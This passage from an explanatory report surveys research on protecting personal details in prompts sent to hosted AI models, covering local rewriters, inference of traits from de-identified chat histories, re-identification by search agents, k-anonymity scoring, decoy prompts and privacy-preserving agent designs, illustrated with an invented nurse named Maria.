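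The local model first checks whether it can hide the protected details without losing the point of the request. If it can't, it answers the request itself. A cover letter for a PhD application, for example, inevitably reveals the applicant's education. Otherwise the local model writes a new prompt, and the rest works as in PAPILLON.

To train and test this, Ramírez and colleagues built PEEP, a set of 15,282 WildChat queries in 64 languages. A model extracted up to 21 kinds of personal detail from each query, including soft ones such as hobbies and habits. A program chose at random which details the user wanted to protect, usually with even odds, and another model wrote these preferences as a profile in one of six tones, from basic to aggressive. One user asks for a letter appealing for medical leave after a traumatic robbery at work. The profile permits sharing the user's mental health details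 but hides their job with the US Postal Service, the reverse of what a typical filter would do.

The table counts an answer as successful if it passes PAPILLON's comparison, with GPT-4o as the hosted model.

| System | Successful answers | Protected details leaked | Permitted details sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Presidio with GPT-4o | 51.0% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with profiles | 52.9% | 8% | 25% |
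| Llama 3.1 8B with profiles, trained | 68.0% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with profiles | 66.6% | 12% | 56% |

After training on PEEP, the 8-billion-parameter model matched a model almost nine times its size and leaked half as much. Better writing alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Ramírez and colleagues trained the same model to imitate GPT-4o's answers and used it alone, it succeeded 51.2% of the time.

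The models' own judgments of relevance also seemed to affect what they shared. The trained model leaked 8% of the protected details that GPT-4o-mini judged a good answer would need, and 5% of the others. The model is therefore slightly less likely to follow a user's instruction to withhold a detail when that detail is useful.

Ramírez and colleagues also tested the trained model on profiles they wrote from a survey of 43 volunteers' real preferences. It leaked 13% of protected details, about twice as much as with random preferences. Nearly half of the volunteers were researchers or PhD students working on AI, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

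### When a private detail improves the answer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how much private details in prompts improve the answers. From a collection of 9,757 real and partly synthetic prompts, they selected 384 that each contained exactly five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompt with and without it, and compared the answers using a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them.

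The effect of removing personal details depended on the purpose of the request. When users wanted a task done, removing details about family, friends or colleagues lowered the score by 14.25, while removing health details raised it by 0.19. In conversations where users wanted company or support, removing health details lowered the score by 5.78. Removing financial details from factual questions raised the score by 0.56, perhaps because those details had distracted the model. The scale has no fixed maximum, so these numbers are useful only relative to each other.

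Liu and colleagues also tried replacing each detail with a realistic fake. For health details in requests to carry out a task, removal scored 14.04 better than replacement, because replacement led the model to base its answer on a false condition. If Maria wanted advice on returning to work and software changed "cancer" to "a broken leg", she would get advice about broken legs. In supportive conversations, replacement scored 1.64 better, since the answer could still express sympathy about something specific.

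Some details reveal the same fact, so removing only one protects little. "Ward nurse post" and "nine years in intensive care" both reveal Maria's profession, so a rewriter would have to hide both to conceal it.

These findings are based on little data. Liu and colleagues divided 1,920 removals, five from each of 384 prompts, among six purposes and seven kinds of detail. In their full collection, only 3% of sensitive statements concern health. If the 384 prompts are similar, there are about ten health removals for each purpose, and a change of 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

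They used the results to train a local model, Veilmind-4B, which decides whether to keep, remove or replace each detail. On 200 test prompts, its privacy mode scored 66.0 for quality and still sent 40.5% of the sensitive statements, while its quality mode scored 87.0 and sent 72.8%.

In the same study, the tuned version of PAPILLON scored 24.9 for quality on PUPA's test prompts, compared with the 85.5 its developers had reported. Liu and colleagues used a different judge, and perhaps different models, and either could change the score substantially. Quality scores, like leakage scores, therefore aren't comparable between studies.

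### Who decides what a task needs

DelegateCI-Bench uses two fixed tables to determine which sensitive details a task needs. Under these tables, code, translations, summaries and multiple-choice questions never need any. The synthetic translation requests can therefore include an irrelevant confession but not a private letter to be translated, although WildChat's users regularly pasted in such letters. For emails and other messages, the tables always treat a name as essential. If the program treated Maria's letter as a message, it would teach a rewriter to send her name, even though a numbered placeholder would work as well.

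The test results also suggest that the labels mark too many spans as essential. The trained rewriter kept only 59.8% of the essential spans in general requests, yet about nine in ten of the final answers passed. Either the hosted model didn't need many of those spans, or the local model made up for the missing ones when it wrote the final answer.

A fixed label can't be right for every hosted model either. Zhou and colleagues could mask 85.7% of the details when GPT-5 was answering, but only 19.3% with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a tiny model. A strong model can fill gaps that a weak one can't, so a rewriter trained on what an older model needs may send a newer one more than it requires.

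People also disagree about how private a detail is. In Zhou and colleagues' study, at least five people compared each pair of masked prompts and chose the one that revealed less. In more than half of the cases, fewer than 80% of them agreed. Among the volunteers in Ramírez and colleagues' survey, 63% were uncomfortable sharing their health history with an assistant and 58% their name. When told that holding details back might worsen the answers, 42% said they would share their health history, the only kind of detail for which willingness rose notably. The necessity rule settles this trade-off between privacy and answer quality the same way for everyone.

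### When Maria wants her illness mentioned

Suppose Maria adds: "Explain that I left for cancer treatment and am now fit to work." Her illness is now part of the task, so the necessity rule appears to allow the local model to send it to the AI company. But she has chosen to tell only the recruiter.

The letter has to mention the illness, but the hosted model may not need to know about it. The local model could ask for "a sentence explaining that the applicant left her last post for REASON and is now fit to work" and then replace REASON with "cancer treatment". Huang and colleagues' definition would favour this, because it is based on what the hosted model needs, not on what the finished text must contain. Their training reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If the illness were on the list of essential spans, a prompt that left it out would keep three of the four, and with α at 0.5 its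 reward would fall from 1 to 0.87, so the rewriter would learn to send the illness.

A placeholder would be less useful if Maria wanted advice on wording the explanation, because tactful phrasing depends on what happened. She could tell the hosted model about "a serious illness, now treated", or accept disclosing the details. A privacy profile would let her make that choice, provided the local model followed it.

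Maria also has to decide how much to tell the recruiter. *Say Something Else* tested this kind of decision with 792 invented scenarios, in which an assistant drafts a reply for someone with a secret and the other person then asks two follow-up questions. When the reply gave a vague reason, a model guessed the exact secret more often from the whole conversation than from the first reply alone, by 11.8 percentage points on average. When the reply gave a plausible false reason, the increase was only 3.9 points. If Maria says "health reasons", she might therefore be asked a question at her interview that she would rather not answer. Follow-up questions would reveal less if she gave a false reason, but she would be lying to an employer.

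She may also raise the subject only after seeing the first draft, with a message such as "add a line about why I left in March". Like PAPILLON, the rewriters and routers tested here handle one message at a time. To follow the rule, a local model would have to detect that the task now needed a detail it had rightly withheld earlier.

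## What can be inferred after names are removed

Redaction and rewriting hide what a prompt states but leave other hints, such as the language someone writes in and the subjects they ask about. A single message may reveal little through these hints, but an assistant's operator can hold years of messages, and de-identified chats also reach outsiders, such as the publishers' lawyers in the *New York Times* case. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella of Rutgers University tested how much a language model can still infer from such text.

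### Guessing country, gender and age

The test used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers knew each person's country, gender and age. Just over a third of the messages contained personal information, but people seldom stated these three traits. Only 1.5% of the messages with personal information included an age, and 0.3% a gender.

Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 to discard every message in which users described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. It made each guess 20 times, starting with the earliest 5% of the user's messages and adding another 5% each time.

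The researchers scored the guesses with *F1*, which combines precision and recall, the two measures used to test Rescriber:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. For example, the model correctly identified 181 of the 360 women, a recall of 0.50. It also labelled 56 men as women, so 181 of its 237 guesses of "female" were right, a precision of 0.76. F1 for women is therefore 0.61. The overall score for a trait averages the groups' F1 scores, giving larger groups more weight.

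| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Software trained on the donors' text | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The software in the middle column used word counts, writing style and topics. Llama, without any training on the donors, did much better on country and gender but barely better on age.

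Most of the signal for country and gender came early. With only the first 5% of a history, or around 50 messages for an average donor, Llama already scored 0.70 on country and 0.71 on gender. Age took much longer to infer. For half of the people whose age bracket it eventually got right, the model needed at least 70% of their history before its answer settled.

Models can also infer other traits from a short history. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation.

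### Whether place names and language stayed in

The country score would mean less if the histories still included place names such as Lagos or Karachi, and Zaman and Garimella give conflicting accounts of whether they did. In the introduction, they describe using software to remove named entities, such as places and organisations, before the test. In the methods section, they describe using that software only to measure disclosure, and only on English messages. If the methods section is right, a request for bus times in Lagos would have stayed in, because the filter for self-descriptions covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity but had no instruction about places.

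The text certainly kept its original language. The researchers attribute Brazil's high score (0.89) partly to Portuguese, since most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Recognising a language is easy, so 0.86 probably overstates what a model could tell from English text without place names. Language may also have helped the model infer gender, because a Brazilian woman usually thanks people with "obrigada" and a man with "obrigado", and Hindi and Urdu verbs often show the speaker's gender.

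Removing names does not make chat histories anonymous. People who release chats usually leave the language unchanged, and anyone who reads them can use it to infer things about the writer.

### Who the model got wrong

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, but only 8% of the men as women. The paper rounds the 46% to half, which is also the share of women the model failed to identify, counting the 14 others who apparently got no usable answer. The model placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and only about a third of those aged 35 to 44, Maria's age group.

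The model also got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, about 140 people in total. According to the paper's introduction, it mislabelled all of them as American or British, but that can't be right, because it gave those labels to only 113 people from all four countries. The other figures imply that it labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

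Llama wrote a short explanation before each guess. Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these explanations and found four recurring assumptions: technical subjects suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and modern interests suggest someone young. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes well.

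Zaman and Garimella conclude that inference harms people in two ways. The first is *exposure*. A young man in India who asks about programming matches the model's assumptions, so it quickly and correctly infers traits that he thought a de-identified history would hide. The second is *misattribution*. A woman in Lagos who asks the same questions may become an American man in an advertiser's records. Her real traits stay hidden, but if companies act on the false ones, she could miss job advertisements meant for Nigerians or women. She also can't correct the records, because she never sees them.

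For 212 of the Indian donors, ChatGPT histories were a better source than Google or YouTube histories for inferring age (0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were best for gender and income, and YouTube searches were best for religion. Chats therefore add to what a company can learn from searches, although the scores for income and voting preference were low for all three sources.

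The donors were younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The main results also come from only one model, which was two years old by the end of 2026. Newer models may infer more or refuse to guess.

### From traits to a name

Knowing that someone is a Nigerian woman of about 30 doesn't identify her, but an AI agent that can search the web may be able to work out a person's name from several traits. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so ten in 40 is not a typical rate.

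In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers from 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. They had a model write an interview with each person about using AI at work, then removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best AI setups correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training, without searching the web.

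Masking the remaining named entities, such as employers and places, gave little protection. On a sample of interviews that the attackers had identified, at least one attacker still succeeded 85.3% of the time. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the attackers' average accuracy, though some attackers dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

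These people had unusually large public profiles, which makes them easier to find than most users. When Wen and Li tried 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, although some they couldn't verify may also have been correct. An agent would probably struggle to find Maria if no web page mentions her nine years in intensive care, but her former colleagues could recognise her without a web search.

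### Estimating how many people fit

A privacy tool could warn Maria, or rewrite her prompt, if it knew how many people fit her description. Li and colleagues' version of privacy-conscious delegation uses such an estimate, the k in k-anonymity. It adapts a method called BRANCH, which Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*. BRANCH works in four steps:

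1. A language model lists the disclosed traits that official statistics might cover, such as a job, a town or an age.
2. It puts the traits in order and decides which depend on which.
3. It turns each trait into a question, such as "What percentage of nurses in Leeds are 41?", and answers it from what it learned in training.
4. Software multiplies the population by all the shares.

The second step matters because some traits go together. The earlier invented figures for Maria treated her traits as independent, and left ten nurses in Leeds of her age and experience. But nurses in their early twenties can't have nine years' experience, so the share who have it must be higher among nurses of 41 than the one in 20 used there. If it is one in ten, another invented figure, multiplying the population of Leeds by the shares for occupation, age and experience gives:

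> k = 800,000 × 1/100 × 1/40 × 1/10 = 20

BRANCH estimates how many people a text fits. With its best model, its estimates were within a factor of five of those people had worked out by hand for 73% of texts. The same model reached 59% when it reasoned step by step without BRANCH. In one case it estimated 2.5 million people for a text that fitted only one.

Even an accurate k can be misread. Zheng and colleagues explain that a k of 1 means someone who already knows the person and the circumstances could recognise them, not that any stranger online could. The first step also drops details that official statistics don't cover. For example, Maria's application for a particular post at St Anne's would leave k unchanged, but the hospital's recruiter could use it to identify her immediately.

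### Scoring anonymity

Li and colleagues wanted to reward a local model for writing prompts with a high k. Dividing k by the whole population would make a poor reward, because a k of 1,000 and a k of 100,000 would both score almost zero. They used logarithms instead, with 400 million, their estimate of the number of English speakers, as the maximum:

> score = log2(k) ÷ log2(400 million)

The base-2 logarithm of k, log2(k), is roughly the number of times you can halve a group of k people before one person is left. It is about 10 for 1,000 people, 17 for 100,000 and 29 for 400 million. A k of 1,000 therefore scores 0.35 and a k of 100,000 scores 0.58. The following table applies the formula to Maria, using the invented shares.

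| What the prompt discloses | k | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse in Leeds, 41, nine years in intensive care, cancer treatment since March | 1 | 0 |
| The same without the cancer treatment | 20 | 0.15 |
| Nurse in Leeds with nine years in intensive care | 400 | 0.30 |
| Nurse in Leeds | 8,000 | 0.45 |
| Nothing that statistics cover | 400 million | 1 |

Removing her age changes the score as much as removing the cancer treatment, because each removal multiplies the number of matching people by 20. A user might see the two details very differently.

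Li and colleagues kept PAPILLON's pipeline and changed only the score used to tune its instructions. The new score combined the quality of the final answer, whether the local model wrote a usable prompt, and the k score. They tuned the instructions on PUPA-SD, the 166 messages in which they had found users disclosing something about themselves. Even messages without a name can be revealing. For example, one user wanted website text for a piano store in Nashville, a description that probably fits only a few businesses.

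The pipeline was then tested on PUPA's 237 test prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the hosted model. The table gives the k score out of 100.

| Local model | Quality, before → after | Leakage, before → after | k score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 → 48.1 | 44.5% → 33.3% | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1% → 11.0% | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 → 82.8 | 24.9% → 35.8% | 96.0 → 94.4 |
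| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 26.9 → 45.6 | 55.0% → 62.1% | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.5 → 64.8 | 54.4% → 63.0% | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4 → 79.7 | 35.1% → 66.5% | 93.7 → 89.4 |

Llama 3.2 3B improved on every measure, reaching a quality of 67.4 with 11.0% leakage. Four of the other five models leaked more after tuning. The k score changed by less than two points for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score fell.

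Leakage could rise because Li and colleagues measured it but left it out of the tuning objective. A prompt that keeps names and companies often gets a better answer, and only the k score in the objective discouraged this. The instructions for finding traits exclude unique identifiers, so phone numbers, email addresses and full postal addresses don't affect that score. A prompt that disclosed only Tom's phone number would get the maximum score of 100.

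The k score had little room to rise because five of the six models started above 93, which corresponds to more than 100 million matching people. Li and colleagues suggest that many rewritten prompts disclosed either nothing or only things the estimator couldn't measure, and that the estimator then defaulted to the full 400 million. If so, it gives the best possible score both to prompts that disclose nothing and to prompts it can't assess. A rare detail that isn't recorded in any census would then look perfectly safe. Li and colleagues haven't yet measured how often the estimator used this default.

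The k score was almost constant, so tuning mostly improved the quality of the answers. The study has no version tuned without the k score, so it's unclear whether the score contributed to Llama 3.2 3B's success. The 166 prompts are too few to train a model on, and nobody has checked the estimates against real population statistics. Li and colleagues propose tuning for low leakage and high k together as the next experiment.

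### Hiding real interests among decoys

K-anonymity offers little protection from the operator if Maria has an account under her own name and email address. The operator already knows who she is, so her prompts matter for what they add to its profile of her. Profiles have commercial value. OpenAI, for one, now shows advertisements that it personalises using the conversation, as Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*

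*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to hinder such profiling. It addresses a weakness of both redaction and rewriting prompts to keep only necessary details, which is that neither can hide what the task reveals. Someone who asks for a therapist nearby reveals a concern about mental health even without mentioning depression. When GPT-4.1 profiled prompts whose PII had been removed, it still assigned an average of 1.93 labels per prompt from a list of interests and traits that advertisers use.

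PromptPET runs on the user's computer and can delete each sensitive detail, generalise it, replace it with a false one, or keep it and add a decoy. To add a decoy to a request for a therapist, the tool also asks for a dentist in a separate request. The hosted model answers both, and the tool deletes the answer about dentists before the user sees it. Separating the two answers worked in 97.6% of cases.

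Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,182 WildChat prompts, with Gemma 3 12B as the local model. GPT-4.1 served as the hosted assistant and built the profiles. The privacy score rises as the profile from the altered prompt differs more from the original profile, and the usefulness score rises as the answer gets closer to the original answer.

| Treatment of every sensitive detail | Privacy | Usefulness |
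|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Replace | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Generalise | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Add a decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PromptPET's choice for each detail | 0.78 | 0.75 |

PromptPET chooses using written rules that a language model improved over 20 rounds of trial and error. At this strength, the rules did almost no better than using decoys for every detail, and they chose one 84.8% of the time. The choice matters more when a user wants light protection, where generalising works slightly better than decoys.

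The decoys' success depends partly on how the score is calculated. If a profile lists both the true interest and a decoy of the same kind, the score averages the two, so the true interest counts as partly hidden even though it is still listed. An advertiser might show ads for both therapists and dentists. Over many prompts, the true interests would also recur while the random decoys changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could compare prompts over time but leave that problem for later work.

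A decoy also leaves the real text in the prompt. If Maria asked for advice about returning to work after cancer treatment, the operator's logs would include both her cancer and an invented condition. The invented condition might make an automatic profile less accurate, but a thief or a safety reviewer would still read about the cancer. The tool deletes some details, such as passwords, when the answer doesn't depend on them.

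PromptPET still failed to protect the profile in 17.5% of prompts. It had altered details in all of these, so the profiler must have relied on the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten comments showed that people do no better at removing such clues by hand. PromptPET added 11.6 seconds to a typical request on a graphics processor, more than doubling the wait for an answer.

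### Which inferences people accept

Some inference is welcome, since an assistant that can tell a user is a beginner can explain things more simply. Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences that the researchers' software had drawn from their chat histories. The software also showed which messages had led to each inference. Participants rated 12 inferences each, six that they had picked and six that the software ranked as most sensitive among the rest. One participant had only 11, for a total of 215.

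Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Still, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but had expected. One woman, told that she might be socially isolated, didn't dispute it but hadn't expected the system to be able to infer it.

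The discomfort took two forms, much like the two harms in the Rutgers study. In 15 cases the software correctly inferred something the person wanted to keep private, such as unpublished research, and in 22 its inference was wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Maria could have the same problem if she pasted in a colleague's CV to copy its layout.

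Of the factors Monteiro and colleagues asked about, who would use the inference affected participants' comfort most. Average comfort was 3.75 when the assistant's operator used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the operator and got something in return, but had not done so with advertisers or outside tools. This is close to the idea in contextual integrity theory that a change of recipient can make a proper flow of information improper. The operator may also be the company selling the advertisements, which complicates the distinction.

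People were more protective of inferences about their relationships than of those about their interests. Some wanted to correct wrong inferences, while others accepted true ones but wanted to limit who could use them. Several wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended. People objected less to being remembered if it saved them time.

The study had only 18 participants, most of them heavy users of AI, so it can't show how common these views are. The researchers' software made the inferences, which may differ from those OpenAI makes. Participants viewed them in private, and no advertiser or employer acted on the results.

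## Assistants that act on email, files and accounts

The tools and designs described so far mostly deal with text the user typed or pasted. An *AI agent* is an assistant that carries out tasks using tools such as a mailbox search, a calendar or a booking form. If Maria tells an agent to book her interview, she types a dozen words, and the agent searches her mailbox for the other details it needs.

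*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes how an assistant handles a request such as "reply to the first email". Software assembles a prompt from the request, the operator's instructions, earlier results and a list of available tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening the email, and the software performs it. The email's text then becomes part of the next prompt, and the cycle repeats for the calendar and the draft reply. With a hosted model, each prompt leaves the device, and the user sees few of them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, traces the privacy risks of agents to four abilities: using tools, storing memories, planning in steps the user never sees, and exchanging messages with other agents.

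*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a programming agent that ran a command to list active programs. The output happened to include the key to an online account. The key became part of the agent's transcript, which went back to the model's provider at every later step. Rescriber couldn't have caught this because it checks only the message box.

### PrivScope: checking each request before it leaves

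*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do most of their work on the user's device. A local model runs the task and calls a hosted model only for parts it can't do well, such as finding a suitable dentist. The local model builds each request from the user's instruction, a stored profile and the history of earlier tasks, and it often includes more than the hosted model needs. For example, a request for a dinner reservation can include times from a client meeting, or a request can give a full address when a neighbourhood would be enough.

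PrivScope, their system, checks each request in four steps:

1. Software splits the request into pieces and records the type and source of each. Contact details, account numbers and payment details go into a table that never leaves the device.
2. The local model decides which of the remaining pieces the hosted model needs and how confident it is. Low-confidence pieces stay on the device. So do pieces from the profile or history, unless the user's instruction explicitly depends on them, and pieces with no traceable source.
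3. Software sets how exact each remaining piece should be. A place can appear as a region, a city, a neighbourhood or an address, and "tooth pain" can become "dental concern". Tests done in advance determine the vaguest level that still gets a usable answer for that type of task.
4. The hosted model returns suggestions. The local model ranks them using the details it held back, such as the exact address and the calendar, and completes the booking.

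The second step applies the same need-based rule as Huang and colleagues' rewriter, but to text that software gathered. It treats that text more strictly than the user's own words.

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 artificial requests for medical appointments, with Llama 3.2 3B as the local model. One fictional user has eczema and a possible sexually transmitted infection, works nights and depends on a bus. They compared PrivScope with Presidio and with prompt-only rewriting, which instructs the local model to rewrite the request with privacy in mind. They then had other models try to recover the private values from the text that left the device.

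| Treatment | Sensitive facts sent | Stored facts sent | Private values recovered | Usable answers, GPT-4o-mini | Usable answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 9.5% | 64.3% | 87% | 89% |
| Prompt-only rewriting | 63.2% | 6.5% | 39.6% | 86% | 85% |
| Presidio | 58.2% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 73% | 63% |
| PrivScope | 56.0% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 82% | 84% |

PrivScope disclosed the least, but 88% of its requests still revealed at least one sensitive fact. Some of these facts were probably necessary, because the test counts details such as "Friday morning" and "near home" as sensitive, and a search for an appointment may need them. Seeam and colleagues describe the first column as covering facts from all sources, but it seems to cover only the user's instruction, because a higher share of PrivScope's requests, 92%, revealed a stored fact.

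PrivScope improves on Presidio by only about two points on sensitive facts. Its clearer advantage is with material that the local model adds on its own. With PrivScope, none of the users' profile facts reached the hosted model, compared with 17.7% without protection, so the stored facts that did get through must have come from earlier tasks. PrivScope also depended less on the choice of local model than prompt-only rewriting did. Across five local models, attackers recovered 19% to 24% of private values after PrivScope and 43% to 65% after prompt-only rewriting.

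Prompt-only rewriting produced slightly more usable answers. An answer counted as usable if at least two of three model judges found suitable options or next steps in it, so the test didn't measure whether an agent could have completed the bookings. A third hosted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable answers to only 9% of the unprotected requests, because it tended to offer general advice instead of naming clinics. PrivScope took about three seconds to check a request on a laptop. Each task involved a single call to the hosted model, so the results are little evidence of how disclosures accumulate over a longer task.

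### PAAC: planning with placeholders

In *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the hosted model plans the whole task and the device carries it out. The device replaces private values with placeholders that show only the type of each value. Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. The hosted model receives only BALANCE and RENT and proposes the action subtract(BALANCE, RENT). Software on the device then puts the numbers back and does the subtraction.

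The local model chooses what to mask, following a checklist that the user can edit. Ordinary software replaces those details and, like Rescriber, keeps a list for restoring the real values. When the hosted model proposes an action, the software restores the values and runs the tool. The local model then summarises the result in a few findings, which go through the same masking before reaching the hosted model. The task ends when both models judge it finished or after ten steps.

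The software also checks that putting the values back into the local model's masked text reproduces the original exactly. If it doesn't, the software keeps only the entries whose values occur in the text. A value on the list stays masked with the same placeholder for the rest of the task, so the hosted model can follow one booking from step to step.

Replacing private details with placeholders suits actions better than paraphrasing them, because tools need exact values. An agent that looks up a flight reservation has to supply its code, such as PEP4E0. PAPILLON might turn this into "the customer's reservation", and a local model would then have to work out which code the hosted model's plan refers to and could pick the wrong one. With a placeholder, the software looks up the code.

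Realistic fake values cause a different problem. If the device sent the hosted model a fake balance of $1,500 and fake rent of $980 for Alice, the model might skip the tool and answer $520. The device couldn't convert that into the right answer, $234. Placeholders such as BALANCE and RENT avoid this because the model can't do arithmetic on them and has to call the tool.

A placeholder also has to keep the features that an agent uses to choose its next action. Xia and Park tested this with 200 artificial tasks involving files and programs. When generic labels such as PATH replaced the private values, four hosted models each completed 2.5% of the tasks. With placeholders that showed the type of value, they completed 20.5% to 38.5%. Xia and Park's tool, SlotGuard, keeps the shape of a file path, turning `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into something like `ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`,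 and replaces passwords with fakes in the same format. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks, close to their results on the original text. But the provider still learns that the user has a sensitive PDF in a legal folder.

### How well PAAC completed its tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on τ²-Bench (tau-squared), in which a customer service agent for an airline or a shop looks up customers' records and changes their bookings or orders while following written rules. They used Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the hosted one. In the table, "masked" means the strictest setting, which hides names, contact details, dates, order numbers, prices and products.

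| System | Airline tasks completed | Airline details leaked | Shop tasks completed | Shop details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, nothing masked | 88.7% | All | 59.6% | All |
| Qwen3-4B alone on the device | 49.3% | None | 37.7% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash, masked by a pattern-based detector | 66.7% | 49.9% | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| PAPILLON, adapted to use tools | 54.7% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 95.5% |
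| PAAC, masked | 64.0% | 15.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% |

PAAC's completion rate was 15 points higher than the local model's on airline tasks and 21 points higher on shop tasks. These gains are much larger than PAPILLON's on business writing, probably because a small model struggles to plan a long task under strict rules. PAPILLON leaked far more on these tasks than the 7.5% reported in its own study. The requests contained whole customer records, and paraphrases that kept the details the tools needed also kept the private details.

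With nothing masked, PAAC completed 84.7% of airline tasks and 89.8% of shop tasks, and the strictest masking lowered those rates by about 21 and 31 percentage points. The drop doesn't show up in the comparison with Gemini on shop tasks, because PAAC's division of labour did much better there than Gemini alone even without masking. With a middle setting that left prices and products visible, PAAC leaked 5.6% of the details it was meant to hide in both settings and completed 69.3% of the shop tasks.

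The leakage figures leave out private details that first appeared in a tool's results, which are the main new source of exposure when an assistant becomes an agent. Yuan and colleagues had three models list the private details in each initial request, then searched the transmitted text for them. The lists were long because these requests already included much of the customer's record.

### Booking Maria's interview

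Suppose St Anne's emails Maria to offer an interview on Tuesday 9 June at 10:00 or Thursday 11 June at 14:00. She tells an agent, "Book my St Anne's interview for a time I'm free and find me a bus there." Her calendar shows a cancer check-up on the Tuesday morning. A search of her mailbox for "St Anne's" also finds a message from Tom, her referee, that includes his phone number. She lives in Headingley, a district of Leeds.

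An agent that relies entirely on a hosted model would send it the two emails and the calendar. PrivScope's local model would read them on the device, choose Thursday and write the reply. It would need the hosted model only to find a bus, and might ask: "Which buses go from Headingley to St Anne's Hospital, Leeds, on a Thursday, arriving by early afternoon?" The question leaves out the interview, the check-up and Tom.

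PAAC would send the hosted model an outline of the whole task. The hosted model would propose a search for emails from HOSPITAL1, and the device would run it with the hospital's real name. The local model might send back NAME2's offer of DATE1 or DATE2. The hosted model would request a calendar check of both dates, receive the result that only DATE2 is free, and draft a reply to EMAIL1 accepting it. The device would fill in the real values and send the email.

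| Detail | Hosted model alone | PrivScope | PAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Full name | Full name | HOSPITAL1 |
| Interview time | Exact | "Thursday, early afternoon" | DATE2 |
| Home address | Exact | "Headingley" | ADDRESS1 |
| Purpose of the trip | Job interview | Nothing | Job interview |
| Check-up | Full calendar entry | Nothing | "Busy", if the summary omits the reason |
| Tom's message | Full text | Nothing | Nothing, if the summary omits it |

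PrivScope needs a local model that can choose a time and write a polite email, which a small model can probably do. PAAC could handle a more complicated task, such as rearranging three appointments to make room, but it would show the provider that the user has a job interview. Under either design, the hospital receives Maria's reply with her real name, because masking protects her only from the company that runs the hosted model.

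### Errors over many steps

Each new email or calendar entry is another chance for the local model to leave a private detail unmasked. If it masked everything private in 98% of steps, and its errors were independent, it would complete a ten-step task without a leak about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and expose something in roughly one task in five.

Better disguises don't protect private details that the detector misses. Yuan and colleagues prove that the share of details leaked is at least the share missed. In one of their tests, a pattern-based detector missed 39.4% of names in short family stories. Replacing the detected names with random substitutes, under a formal privacy guarantee, left leakage at about 40% however strong the guarantee was. PAAC's local model missed none of the names.

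A detail can also leak in parts. Xia and Park planted 852 passwords and keys in artificial agent transcripts. Replacing them with fakes in the right format still exposed 23.5% of them, because some were split across steps or embedded in other text. The full version of SlotGuard links such fragments to the original and exposed none. It relies on patterns and keywords to make these links, so it could still miss a secret that a later message only described.

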